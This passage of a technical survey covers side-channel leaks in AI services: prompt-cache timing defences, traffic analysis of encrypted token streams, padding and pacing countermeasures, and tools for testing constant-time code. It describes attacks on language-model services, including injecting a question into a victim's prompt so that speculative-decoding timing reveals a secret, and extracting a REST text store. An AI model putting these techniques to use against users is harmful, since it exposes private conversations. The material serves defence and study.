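where r runs from the median error to the point that only a share ε of misses exceed. A hit is ready early and leaves when the wait ends, so it has left by r with probability G(r). A miss must also be ready, so its probability is F(r)G(r). The difference is

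G(r) − F(r)G(r) = (1 − F(r))G(r) = ε

throughout that range, which limits the observer's advantage to ε. The experiments used ε = 0.01. The guarantee requires an accurate estimate of F and hits that are ready before the range begins, so the service forgoes a hit on another machine if it might finish too late.

The execution mode times the release without such an estimate. It queues a virtual request to reserve capacity for the computation that the cache hit skips. Other waiting requests use that capacity for their own computation, dummy tokens fill the rest, and the system releases the answer when the virtual request finishes. There are often too few suitable requests, so 39% of all the tokens computed in one workload were dummies.

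The table shows how much work two fully loaded machines completed, relative to unprotected sharing. Requests in one workload mostly reuse text from their own account, while those in the other more often reuse documents that several accounts share.

| Arrangement | Mostly own text | More shared documents |
|---|---|---|
| Isonomy, prediction mode | 0.984 | 0.977 |
| Separate cache for each account | 0.945 | 0.802 |
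| Isonomy, execution mode | 0.480 | 0.518 |
| No reuse | 0.381 | 0.434 |

The prediction mode outperforms separate caches, even though it isolates every request, because it still reuses text from other accounts. In exchange, customers lose the faster start that a cache hit would give them. In the first workload, the service delayed answers with cache hits by an average of 340 milliseconds and other answers by 19. Making each conversation its own sharing group would restore most of the speed, since 89% of the reusable text in that workload came from the same conversation. In one run with such groups, even the execution mode matched unprotected throughput.

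Without protection, a single probe detected openings of 16,384 tokens with an advantage of 0.93 to 0.98. The advantage was about 0.2 for 7,168 tokens and close to zero for 2,048 tokens, because queueing delays of several seconds hid the time saved by caching. With Isonomy, no estimated advantage exceeded 0.07 in either mode. The highest estimate came from only 229 probes per case and had an upper bound of 0.175, so the evidence for very long openings is imprecise. For 7,168 tokens, with thousands of probes, no upper bound exceeded 0.045.

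Mixture-of-experts models needed an extra fix because their speed depends on which experts the text activates. On one such model, the execution mode at first leaked cache hits with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87. Sun and Xiao reduced the advantage to at most 0.034 by filling the reserved places with the hit's own text instead of arbitrary dummy tokens.

### When other requests reveal the hit

Delaying the answer to a request that hits the cache can still reveal the hit, because the machine skips part of the prompt and the requests queued behind it finish earlier. In *Where the Savings Go*, a hit of 1,024 tokens on an otherwise idle machine made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. On a machine with realistic traffic at up to half its capacity, an attacker who timed only such later requests could detect cached texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least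 0.98. With two or four machines, texts of at least 4,096 tokens remained detectable.

Isonomy therefore suits only services where customers cannot notice one another's load. Sun and Xiao define load visibility as an observer's advantage in telling whether another request is present. If a request's load visibility is Λ₁ when it hits the cache and Λ₂ when it misses, the observer can tell a hit from a miss with an advantage of at most Λ₁ + Λ₂, because both are compared with the same case, where the request is absent.

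Their test on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs used prompts of roughly 100,000 tokens, which should disturb other requests more than any likely cache hit would. In the main runs, the largest upper bound for an unrelated request was 0.037, so a hit should give that observer an advantage of at most 0.074. The test requires no cache hits, so a provider can run it before introducing any sharing.

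The result covers only the timing patterns, request routes and one small model per service that Sun and Xiao tested. They could not choose which machine served a request, so an attacker who found a way to share the victim's machine, or waited for an unusually quiet moment, might do better. They also tested requests with a shared opening, which a service is more likely to send to the same machine, but ran only about 200 of these trials per service. The upper bound for OpenAI in that test was 0.138.

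The test also doesn't detect a side effect of the execution mode, in which a hit can let another request run ahead of its turn. A separate attack on Isonomy that targeted this effect had an estimated advantage of at most 0.027. Hiding the response time also doesn't help if the output itself differs between hits and misses. In the 2024 audit, Gu and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's embeddings changed by around one part in 10,000 or less when the response was fast enough to suggest a hit.

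For a hospital that runs its own model on a few machines, salts are the safer choice. A large provider that passes the load-visibility test can consider Isonomy, but its customers should not expect faster answers from other people's text. *Where the Savings Go* proves that any benefit a customer can observe from that text also reveals information about it. If a customer can distinguish between two versions of one other account's text with an advantage of at most ε, replacing one version with the other can change the customer's average delay, capped at R seconds, by at most Rε. With a cap of 10 seconds and an ε of 0.01, that text can save the customer at most a tenth of a second on average.

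### Is public text safe to share?

The designs also differ on text that anyone can read:

| Design | First correct guess | Public text |
|---|---|---|
| Salts or separate caches | hidden across the boundary | same treatment as private text |
| CacheSolidarity | visible | same treatment as private text |
| *Mirage*, default setting | visible | shared at full speed |
| Isonomy | hidden | same treatment as private text |

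*Mirage* exempts public templates and general questions because they contain no secrets and account for much of the cache reuse between customers. In a *Mirage* test that used only public prompts, separate caches raised the typical delay before the first token by about 45% on the 14-billion-parameter model. *Mirage*'s method raised the delay by at most 1.5%.

Sun and Xiao make no exemption for public documents, because a hit on one still shows that somebody used it and roughly when. For example, a hit on a public leaflet about an HIV drug reveals the private fact that one of the hospital's patients has just asked about it. Their argument is convincing for documents that users choose, but much weaker for instructions that a busy service puts at the start of every prompt. Those are almost always in the cache, so a hit on them reveals only that the service is running, and the operator can share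 them at full speed.

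## Reading encrypted token streams from outside

Someone on the café's Wi-Fi can learn about the patient's conversation just by recording the answer as it passes, whereas an attacker has to send requests to learn something from a prompt cache.

As *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) explains, modern protocols encrypt a message's content but barely change its length or timing, so an observer can still see each packet's time, size and direction. A chatbot that streams its answer may send one token per packet, in which case these details can reveal the number of tokens, the length of each and when the model produced it.

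### Token lengths

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example in which a model answers a question about Portugal. A 95-byte packet carries the token "Port", then a 93-byte packet carries "ug". The other 91 bytes are the same each time, so subtracting them leaves the token lengths, 4 and 2.

Millions of sentences can fit one sequence of token lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, narrowed the candidates with a language model that turns lengths into likely text. They trained it on the target assistant's writing style and gave it context from other sentences in the answer. Against ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, it accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and identified the topic of 55%, though an attacker cannot tell which reconstructions are right. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples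 but found that accuracy varied widely with other prompts and models.

The original method no longer works on many APIs because they send several tokens per packet, and OpenAI's also varies the number. But *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most chatbots still exposed the length of each token, and that even when tokens are grouped, the packet size can reveal their number and combined length. On DeepSeek's API, each token adds about 264 bytes of formatting, so an 804-byte packet must hold three tokens, with 804 − 3 × 264 = 12 characters between them.

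They trained classifiers to sort conversations into ten medical or ten legal topics, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time:

| Service | Tokens per packet | Medical topic correct | Legal topic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 1 | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | 1–3 | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's API | about 2 | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Another developer's chatbot, built on GPT | 1 | 92.0% | 89.2% |

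*NetEcho* also reconstructs whole conversations. The attacker uses the same service to build a library of conversations and their traffic. A language model then drafts text that resembles the closest matches in the library and fits the observed lengths. The attacker sends the guessed question to the service, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and repeats. On average, this recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation. But the medical prompts followed a fixed form that asked which disease on a list best matched the symptoms, so a free-form conversation should be harder to reconstruct.

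### Total length

The length of an answer can reveal information about it even if the service sends it all at once. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) describes an attack that estimates the number of tokens in a translation from the response time and uses it to identify the language. The attack works because models split some languages into many more tokens than others, up to 13 times as many as English for the same content. The observer calculates the number of bytes per token and the ratio of output bytes to input bytes, then compares both with profiles of known languages. Using response times measured over a network, the attack identified the language with an average precision of 76% to 83% on three translation models. It assumes that the user translates several texts into the same language.

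In the same study, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie inferred the results of classification tasks. Suppose the hospital asks a model to label each message "urgent" or "routine" and explain why. If the explanations for urgent messages tend to be longer, the response time reveals something about the label. In a test over the internet, they inferred GPT-4o's label with a success rate of 74.7%. Examples in the prompt can make the leak worse if their explanations are longer for one label than for another. The hospital could avoid the problem by requesting only the label, in a form that always has the same number of tokens.

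### Bursts from speculative decoding

Speculative decoding makes predictable text arrive in bursts, and the pattern of bursts differs from one answer to another.

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, showed that commercial services already leaked information about users' requests through response timing. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on easy and hard requests, but the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy ones, such as counting to 100. By timing packets from GPT-3.5, they distinguished a request for the first 50 numbers from one for 50 random numbers with 94.7% accuracy. On ChatGPT's website, they used packet times and sizes to distinguish medical questions from programming questions with about 80% accuracy.

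Timing alone was only 60% accurate on Claude 3 Opus because some packets held several tokens. Using packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held raised accuracy to 100%. All these models are now out of date, and the classifiers became outdated even faster. One trained on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

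An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can learn more. In a laboratory test, the prompt contained a secret number, and Carlini and Nasr added a question asking whether its first digit was, say, 7. They phrased the question so awkwardly that the small model always predicted "no", while the large model usually produced the correct answer. When the correct answer was "yes", the large model rejected the small model's prediction, which delayed the next token. The attacker never saw the answer, but could tell from the timing, with 97.2% accuracy, whether the digit was right.

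An observer who only listens can often learn more about these bursts from packet sizes than from timing. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) placed a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from its user and tried to identify which of 50 known medical questions the user had asked. They identified the right question 77.6% of the time using packet sizes but only 14.4% of the time using the gaps between packets, compared with 2% for guessing. Simulating heavy load on the server reduced timing-based accuracy to 6.4% but did not affect the sizes. When they set the model to vary its answers more, size-based accuracy fell to 24%.

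A real observer would rarely have the exact list of questions. In a test on three other systems, Wei and colleagues trained the classifier on a separate list of common diseases. It picked a disease with symptoms similar to those of the correct one 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing from the same list.

One form of speculative decoding, REST, takes its guesses from a store of existing text, such as past conversations. A burst of tokens shows that the phrase is in the store, so an ordinary user can extract the store's contents by requesting text and noting which parts arrive together. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 sequences in three hours. An operator who uses REST should fill the store only with public text.

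### One topic among 10,000 conversations

In most of these experiments, the attacker chose from a short list. A government looking for people who ask about a banned subject has to find them among everyone who asks about anything else. McDonald and Bar Or designed Whisper Leak with this case in mind. They sent 100 versions of a question about money laundering 100 times each to all 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They kept 20 versions out of the training data to test whether the classifiers could recognise new wordings.

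Their main score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The score is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Perfect detection scores 100%, and guessing would have scored about 50% in this test. Thirteen of the 28 models scored 98% or higher. The table shows five of the 28, with precision projected for one conversation about the topic per 10,000 others:

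| Model | Tokens per packet | Area | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 1 | 98.0% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 91.2% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 84.0% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini's precision is 10.5% because even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms when the target topic is rare. Suppose an observer records a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering. The classifier catches half of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 2,343 of the others. That gives 50 correct alarms and 427 false ones, so the precision is 50/477, or 10.5%.

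The projection for GPT-4.1 mini apparently rests on a single false alarm among 2,343 unrelated test questions, because 2,343 is a fifth of all the unrelated questions, the same share as the versions kept for testing. A precision of 100% would then mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of that size. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 780, at 95% confidence. At 50% recall, this would produce about 1,280 false alarms for every 50 correct detections, a precision of under 4%. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that their precision figures are projections limited by the amount of data. The experiment shows that the topic leaks strongly, but not that mass surveillance would produce no false alarms.

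Even at 10.5% precision, the classifier would be useful to a government because it would narrow a million conversations to 477 that deserve a closer look. If it flagged two conversations by the same person, the probability that the flags were correct would rise from 10.5% to about 99%, assuming the errors were independent and both conversations had the same topic. The errors would not be independent for someone who often asks similar questions, such as a law student.

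More recent work suggests that AI agents leak in the same way. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task. They identified the kind of task from encrypted traffic with up to 90.7% accuracy, and could still detect it when they had only one agent's traffic. For ordinary requests to ten open models, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of prompt (one of six) with 76.7%. Those tests used only 60 different prompts and assumed that the observer had labelled recordings of every candidate. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that an observer needs classifiers for each agent and provider, and still gets only a probable answer.

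### Why constant-time code does not help

Constant-time code normally treats a message's length as public, but in a token stream the length is part of the secret. Even a constant-time cipher produces more output for "pneumonia" than for "flu".

Even if every instruction on the server took a fixed time, speculative decoding could still produce four tokens in one step and one in the next. Switching off speculative decoding would remove these bursts, but Wei and colleagues report that the technique makes models two to five times as fast, and token lengths would still leak without it. The server instead has to control the size, timing and number of packets it sends.

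### Padding, grouping and a steady pace

The most common defence adds a random amount of meaningless text to each packet. Others make all packets the same size, send several tokens together, or insert dummy packets. The table shows how well attacks worked before and after each defence. The rows for GPT-4o mini give McDonald and Bar Or's area score, and the other rows give Wei and colleagues' accuracy in identifying one of 50 questions.

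| Defence | System | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini (Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% | slightly more traffic |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | REST | 100% | 27–34% | 5 to 9 times as much text data |
| Packets of 1,024 bytes | three methods, including REST | up to 100% | 2% (guessing) | 230 times as much text data |
| Groups of five tokens | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% | text appears in small jumps |
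| Groups from 20 steps | REST | 100% | 52% | longer gaps between pieces of text |
| Dummy packets | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times as much traffic |

Random padding hides the length of a single token much better than the length of an answer. Suppose each packet gets between 0 and 36 extra characters. Over 400 packets, the padding adds about 7,200 characters, with a standard deviation of only 214. An observer can therefore estimate the answer's length well by subtracting 7,200. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that such totals, along with timing, explain why their attack still partly worked.

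McDonald and Bar Or no longer consider the attack a practical risk on Azure with padding. That is plausible if the attacker is searching everyone's traffic. Before the padding, GPT-4o mini on Azure had a similar score in their main test, 93.4%, and the attack's projected precision at 20% recall was only 1.5%. But if one in ten of a suspect's conversations were about the topic, the same error rate would give a precision of about 95%. Random padding therefore protects the general public better than it protects someone already under suspicion.

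In McDonald and Bar Or's simulations, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the leak for most models, but not for GPT-4o mini. The attack still scored 99.1% against a Qwen model from Alibaba that already sent more than four tokens per packet.

Packets of equal size hide both token lengths and the number of tokens in each packet. The 230-fold increase overstates the overhead because it counts only the text, which averages four or five bytes per packet. With the 150 bytes of formatting that Carlini and Nasr found in Claude's stream, the whole packet would grow less than eightfold. However, equal sizes do not hide timing, so a complete defence has to control both size and timing. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) makes the general point that padding changes only size and delays change only timing.

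The server can control timing by sending packets at a constant rate, with a dummy packet whenever no text is ready. Carlini and Nasr calculated the overhead from the speed of GPT-4o in 2024. One packet every 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase traffic by 50% to 300%. One every 80 milliseconds would increase traffic by less than 10% but delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. At that rate, each packet would need room for eight tokens if the model writes 100 tokens a second.

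The end of a constant-rate stream still reveals the length of the answer. To limit this, the server could keep sending dummy packets until the stream has lasted 10, 20, 40 or 80 seconds. An answer that takes 24 seconds would then produce 40 seconds of traffic, but the patient would have the full text after 24. As with the time slots for guardrail responses, four possible durations reveal at most two bits. The dummy packets would also fill any pause caused by a slow guardrail check.

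Streaming equal-sized packets at a constant rate is the strongest of these defences. At about 1,200 bytes every 80 milliseconds, it uses 15 kilobytes a second, far less than a video call. Random padding is easier to introduce, because the service only has to add a field that its customers' software ignores.

Sending the whole answer at once hides token lengths and bursts, but the total size and response time remain visible. It also makes the patient wait, since at 100 tokens a second, a 400-token answer would appear after four seconds instead of starting almost immediately. A virtual private network (VPN) prevents anyone monitoring the café's Wi-Fi from seeing which service the patient is using, but does not by itself change the pattern of packets.

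### What providers have deployed

The most detailed public accounts of providers' defences date from 2024 and 2025:

| Service | Defence | Introduced or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's Workers AI and AI Gateway | random padding | 2024 |
| OpenAI's API | random padding | August 2025 |
| xAI | unspecified | August 2025 |
| Mistral | random padding | September 2025 |
| Microsoft Azure | random padding | October 2025 |
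| ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots | grouping, and padding to several thousand bytes | by October 2025 |
| Claude and Gemini APIs | grouping only | by October 2025 |
| DeepSeek's API | groups of one to three tokens | by October 2025 |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | none | October 2025 |

The entries for chatbots and for the Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek APIs come from Zhang, Wu and colleagues, and most of the others come from McDonald and Bar Or. McDonald and Bar Or add that some providers declined to act or never replied. Services may have changed since, so a customer in late 2026 should record some of its own traffic and check whether packet sizes still vary with the length of the text. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used Whisper Leak outside research.

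A provider's padding may not reach the patient, because the hospital's software extracts the text from the padded stream and sends it on to the patient's browser, often one token at a time and without padding. In the *NetEcho* tests, this made a chatbot built on GPT easier to attack than GPT-4o's own API. The attack identified 92.0% of medical topics correctly for the chatbot and 73.0% for the API. The hospital therefore has to pad or group the text again on its own server. Customers can switch off OpenAI's padding to save bandwidth, according to its documentation, if they trust the network between their application and the API. Even if the hospital trusts that connection, it still has to protect the one to the patient, which runs through the café's Wi-Fi.

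## Testing a pipeline for timing leaks

Masks, cache salts and padded packets protect a secret only if they work on the machines that handle it, and a compiler update or a misconfigured proxy can undo any of them. Operators can check these protections by inspecting the code for branches and memory addresses that depend on a secret, or by running the code many times with different secrets and comparing the times. Inspection finds leaks far too small to measure and often identifies the responsible line, but it relies on assumptions about what the hardware reveals. Measurement doesn't need those assumptions, so it can detect timing differences caused by a slow division or a change in clock speed, but it misses differences that are small compared with the noise.

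### Following a secret through the code

Programmers use a tool called Valgrind to find memory errors. Its memory checker keeps track of data that the program has never set, follows it through copies and calculations, and prints a warning when a branch or a memory address depends on it. In 2010 Adam Langley turned this into a test for timing leaks. His ctgrind marks a secret as uninitialised memory, so each warning shows a place where the program may break the rules of constant-time code. With Valgrind's own markers, the test of a key check looks like this:

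```c
VALGRIND_MAKE_MEM_UNDEFINED(key, 32);        // treat the key as secret
int ok = equal(guess, key, 32);
VALGRIND_MAKE_MEM_DEFINED(&ok, sizeof ok);   // the verdict is public
if (ok) open_account();
```

Valgrind prints a warning if `equal` stops at the first wrong byte, because it then branches on the key, but prints nothing if `equal` reads every byte before deciding. The verdict also depends on the key, so without the third line, which declares it public, the final `if` would cause a false alarm. Wrongly declaring a value public hides every leak that follows from it. Bernstein and colleagues made that mistake with the re-encrypted ciphertexts in KyberSlash.

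ctgrind no longer works with recent versions of Valgrind and Linux. Fourné, De Almeida Braga and colleagues, in *These results must be false*, describe two replacements: Timecop, which uses the standard Valgrind, and MemSan, which uses a memory checker built into the Clang compiler. Both examine only the code that runs during the test. MemSan also ignores any part of the program that the developer compiled without it, so a leak in a ready-made library can go unnoticed. The warnings cover branches and addresses but not slow instructions, so the division in KyberSlash would pass.

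### Comparing runs and proving them equal

Another method records which instructions and addresses a program uses, repeats this with different secrets, and compares the records. *DATA* (Weiser, Zankl and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to compiled cryptographic programs. Microwalk, the tool Geimer and Maurice used to trace leaks to compiler passes, works the same way, but they warn that one leak can keep it from detecting another.

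The main weakness of testing with random keys is that it can miss rare cases. For example, a program might take a different branch for one key in 256, such as keys that begin with a zero byte. Sixteen random keys, the number Geimer and Maurice used, would include such a key only 6% of the time. A tester would need about 770 random keys for a 95% chance of including one, so adding the unusual keys deliberately is better.

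A formal proof covers all the secrets at once. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, in *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis*, give the definition that such a proof has to satisfy. Let Beh(P, i) be everything an observer could record while program P processes input i, meaning the outcome of each branch and the address of each memory access. The program is constant-time if

Beh(P, i₁) = Beh(P, i₂)

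for every two inputs i₁ and i₂ whose public parts are the same. For a function that encrypts a message, the public part might be the message's length. Comparing traces checks this equation for a few pairs of inputs, and a proof establishes it for all of them.

Fourné and colleagues compare what a clean result guarantees:

| Method | Tools | What a clean result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Marking secrets | ctgrind, Timecop, MemSan | the code that ran, with the public inputs tried |
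| Symbolic execution, which runs the code on unknowns instead of numbers | BINSEC/REL, haybale-pitchfork | all secrets, up to a limit on the length of loops |
| Static proof | ctverif | all inputs, if the hardware leaks only what the proof assumes |
| Timing measurement | dudect | no guarantee |

A proof that source code is constant-time doesn't cover branches that the compiler adds later, and compiled code is harder to analyse. One workaround is to analyse the output of a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something closer to source code, but decompilers can remove leaks that are present in the machine code. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues tested this approach on compiled Kyber code in which Clang had replaced a mask with a branch on each secret message bit. The decompiler RetDec turned the branch back into a harmless selection, so ctverif correctly classified the decompiled program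 as constant-time even though the real one still leaked. The researchers then ran five decompilers on five small leaky programs, and each decompiler removed at least two of the leaks.

Arranz-Olmos and colleagues also constructed leaky programs that ctverif and BinSec accept, because both tools convert a program internally before analysing it, and the conversion can remove the leak. These examples are artificial and don't discredit either tool for ordinary code, but they show that the conversion must also be proved to preserve leaks. The researchers modified RetDec so that it does.

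Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, uses BinSec in cargo-checkct (Ledger, 2024), a tool that lets developers of Rust libraries check their compiled code for timing leaks after every change. The tool's guarantee holds only if each instruction takes the same time whatever numbers it processes. This is not true of division, so developers also need to search the machine code for division instructions or measure the running time.

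### Measuring time with dudect

The best-known measuring tool is dudect, by Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede. Its name comes from their paper's title, "dude, is my code constant time?", and its core is about 350 lines long. The developer writes one function that prepares the inputs and another that runs the code under test once. dudect assigns each run at random to one of two classes. Most testers, according to Trail of Bits, use the same fixed input for every run in one class and a new random input for each run in the other. dudect records how long each run takes and compares the two averages with Welch's t-test:

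t = (m₀ − m₁) / √(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the average times of the two classes, s₀ and s₁ their standard deviations, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of runs. The denominator is the noise that remains after averaging, so t measures the difference between the averages as a multiple of that noise. The usual threshold is 4.5 in either direction. This convention comes from testing chips for leaks through power draw, and CRoCS, a research group at Masaryk University, traces dudect's method to the same field. If the two classes have the same distribution and the runs are independent, t exceeds this threshold by chance about once in 150,000 tests.

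Suppose a tester collects a million runs per class and the times have a standard deviation of 200 cycles. The denominator is

200 × √(2/1,000,000) ≈ 0.283 cycles,

so the smallest measured difference that reaches the threshold is 4.5 × 0.283 ≈ 1.3 cycles. A true difference of exactly that size would reach it only half the time, because noise is as likely to lower t as to raise it. To catch a leak 95% of the time, it has to be about 1.7 cycles. With 10,000 runs per class instead of a million, both figures are ten times as large.

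In sample results from Reparaz and colleagues, t reached 1,271 after 370,000 runs of a comparison that stops at the first difference. For an elliptic-curve function with a deliberate leak, t was only 0.36 after the first 10,000 runs but passed 23 soon after 20,000. For a constant-time comparison, t was still below 3 after 70 million runs. If a leak exists, t keeps growing with the square root of the number of runs; otherwise it only fluctuates.

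### How measurements mislead

The t-test works best when the noise follows a bell curve, but running times have a long tail because the operating system sometimes interrupts a program. If one run in 1,000 takes 50,000 cycles longer, the standard deviation in the example rises from 200 to about 1,600 cycles, and the smallest detectable difference rises from 1.3 to about 10 cycles. dudect therefore repeats the test at 100 different cut-offs, each time removing the runs slower than the cut-off. Comparing averages also misses some leaks completely. If a function always takes 40 microseconds for one secret and takes either 10 or 70 with equal probability for another, the averages are the same, even though a single measurement is enough to distinguish the two secrets.

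Measurements can also influence one another. When a processor heats up, a cache fills or a background task starts, the next thousand runs are all slower. A tester who times one secret first and then the other will mistake this drift for a leak, so the order must be random. Random order isn't always enough. Kario (2023) found this in *Out of the Box Testing* with a server that only counted down from the number it received. He sent it the same number under two labels, and with 200,000 observations the test reported a difference eight times out of ten, although he had set its false alarm rate to one in 10,000. The program sending the numbers behaved slightly differently for each label, for example in how long it paused between connections, and this affected the server.

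Kario eliminated the excess false alarms by generating all the inputs in advance, shuffling them and saving them in a file, so that the sending program ran identical instructions for every input. He also compared each measurement only with its neighbour from the other class, which cancels slow drift. With these precautions, he could detect a difference of one clock cycle between programs on the same machine, using a few hundred thousand measurements, and a difference of 10 nanoseconds across a metropolitan network.

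Repeated testing causes false alarms too. Someone who checks the result after every batch and stops at the first alarm is more likely to mistake random variation for a leak. dudect runs 102 t-tests each time it checks, so it reports a leak only when t exceeds 10, rather than 4.5. In the example above, that means a difference of about 2.8 cycles. The higher threshold prevents nearly all false alarms but misses more small leaks.

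The most serious mistake is to treat a passed test as proof that code is constant-time. Reparaz and colleagues ask whether a pass proves this and answer "Absolutely not." A test compares only the inputs that the tester chose. An attacker exploiting KyberSlash, for instance, recovers a key using specially constructed ciphertexts, and random ciphertexts may not show the same timing pattern.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and treat every timing difference as exploitable. In 2024 a group at Ruhr University Bochum reported an exploitable leak in NSS, Mozilla's cryptographic library, and Mozilla at first confirmed it. The timing difference was real, but Robert Relyea pointed out that an attacker could not tell from it which error had occurred, which the attack required. Dunsche, Maehren and colleagues then withdrew the claim in *Errata Slip #2*.

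### RTLF and SILENT

The NSS result came from RTLF (Dunsche, Maehren and colleagues, *With Great Power Come Great Side Channels*, 2024), which lets the tester choose the false-alarm rate. It compares the two classes at nine points: the times within which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the runs finish. To estimate how much these points vary by chance, RTLF draws two random samples from one class's measurements and compares them, repeating this 10,000 times. For a false-alarm rate of 9%, it allows each point a 1% chance of error, so it reports a leak if the difference between the classes at any point is larger than 99% of those chance differences.

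The table shows how often three methods reported a leak in 1,000 trials with artificial programs. The leaky program took about 1% longer for one class. Dunsche and colleagues set RTLF and the plain t-test to a false-alarm rate of 9%.

| Program | Runs per class | dudect | Welch's t-test alone | RTLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 30,000 | 0% | 30.6% | 5.9% |
| No leak | 500,000 | 0% | 8.8% | 2.7% |
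| 1% slower | 30,000 | 0.2% | 43.8% | 22.6% |
| 1% slower | 500,000 | 50.9% | 31.6% | 97.5% |

The plain t-test did badly in both respects. At 30,000 runs, it falsely reported a leak in nearly a third of its tests on a leak-free program, so its higher detection rate there means little. RTLF kept false alarms within its limit and, with enough runs, found almost every leak. Dunsche and colleagues used RTLF to test 823 versions of eleven TLS libraries and found that most of the libraries had long been vulnerable to at least one of three known attacks.

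RTLF assumes that the measurements are independent, and it reports even the tiniest difference if the sample is large enough. Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *SILENT*, address both problems. Their tool, also called SILENT, estimates how long one measurement influences later ones and resamples in blocks of that length. The tester also states the largest difference Δ that doesn't matter. If q(X, k) is the time within which a share k of the runs in class X finish, SILENT reports a leak only when the data contradict the statement

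max over k of |q(X, k) − q(Y, k)| ≤ Δ.

RTLF had reported a leak in the mbedTLS library, but nobody could find a cause in the code. The measurements turned out to depend strongly on one another, and SILENT reported no leak.

SILENT can also use a small trial to estimate how many measurements a test needs. For the KyberSlash division, which takes about 20 cycles longer for some secrets, Dunsche and colleagues made 300 trial measurements with Δ at 5 cycles. SILENT estimated that 785 measurements would give a 90% chance of detecting the leak, but with that many it detected the leak only 69% of the time. When they planned for a leak of 15 cycles instead, the estimate rose to 1,826 and the detection rate to 92%. For a web login that took longer if the username existed, the estimate was fairly good within a local network (1,061 measurements, when about 1,200 were needed) but far too low over the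 internet (1,846, when about 7,000 were needed). A tester should therefore plan for a smaller leak than the one they expect and, when measuring over the internet, collect several times the estimated number of measurements.

The choice of Δ depends on the attacker. Kario detected differences of less than ten cycles, or a few nanoseconds, over ordinary network cables. An older rule of thumb treats differences below 100 nanoseconds as unexploitable over a local network, but that threshold is too high for a service that shares a data centre with strangers.

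A pass from SILENT doesn't prove that the difference is below Δ. The test limits the rate of false alarms but not of missed leaks, so a sample that is too small or too noisy will usually pass. *tacet 0.4.2*, a testing library for Rust, makes this limitation harder to overlook. The developer specifies an attacker, such as one on a neighbouring network, and the library can return "inconclusive" or "unmeasurable" as well as pass or fail.

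### Why developers leave the tools unused

By 2023 researchers had built dozens of tools for detecting timing leaks, yet people still regularly found leaks in cryptographic libraries. *A Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerabilities Detection* (2023) suggests that either the tools miss the leaks or developers don't use the tools. Jancar, Fourné and colleagues found support for the second explanation when they surveyed 44 developers of 27 prominent open-source libraries for *They're not that hard to mitigate* (2022). The developers knew about timing attacks and the damage they can do, but often gave priority to other problems because they expected protection to take a huge amount of time. More than 60% used no tool. Many complained that the tools were hard to use or unmaintained, and some distrusted statistical tests because of false alarms and weak guarantees.

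Fourné and colleagues then watched 24 computer science students work with six of the tools for up to two days each. Only Timecop scored above the average of 68 on a standard usability scale, with 71. ctverif, which offers the strongest guarantee, scored 31. Ten of the students never managed to run any of them on a real library, even with the tools already installed and a tutorial to follow. Professional developers would know their own code better, but they would also have to install the tools themselves.

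AI coding agents could take over much of this work. Trail of Bits' *constant time testing*, a set of instructions for such agents, recommends detecting leaks with dudect, locating them with Timecop, and adding formal verification where the stakes are high. But AI models also introduce timing flaws, such as the division left in the AI-generated ML-DSA code. An agent that writes both the code and its test can repeat its mistake in the test. A person should at least check which values the test treats as secret, since one wrong label can let leaky code pass.

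### A plan for an AI service

In an AI service, the secret may be a key, a patient's question or a guardrail's verdict, and no single tool can test for leaks of all of them. Testing each layer separately shows where a timing difference arises. Testing the whole service then shows how much of that difference an outsider can detect.

| Layer | Classes to compare | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
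| Compiled security code | a fixed secret and random ones; ordinary and unusual secrets | build, processor, processor modes |
| Model | different texts with the same number of tokens | input shape, output length, batch, cache state |
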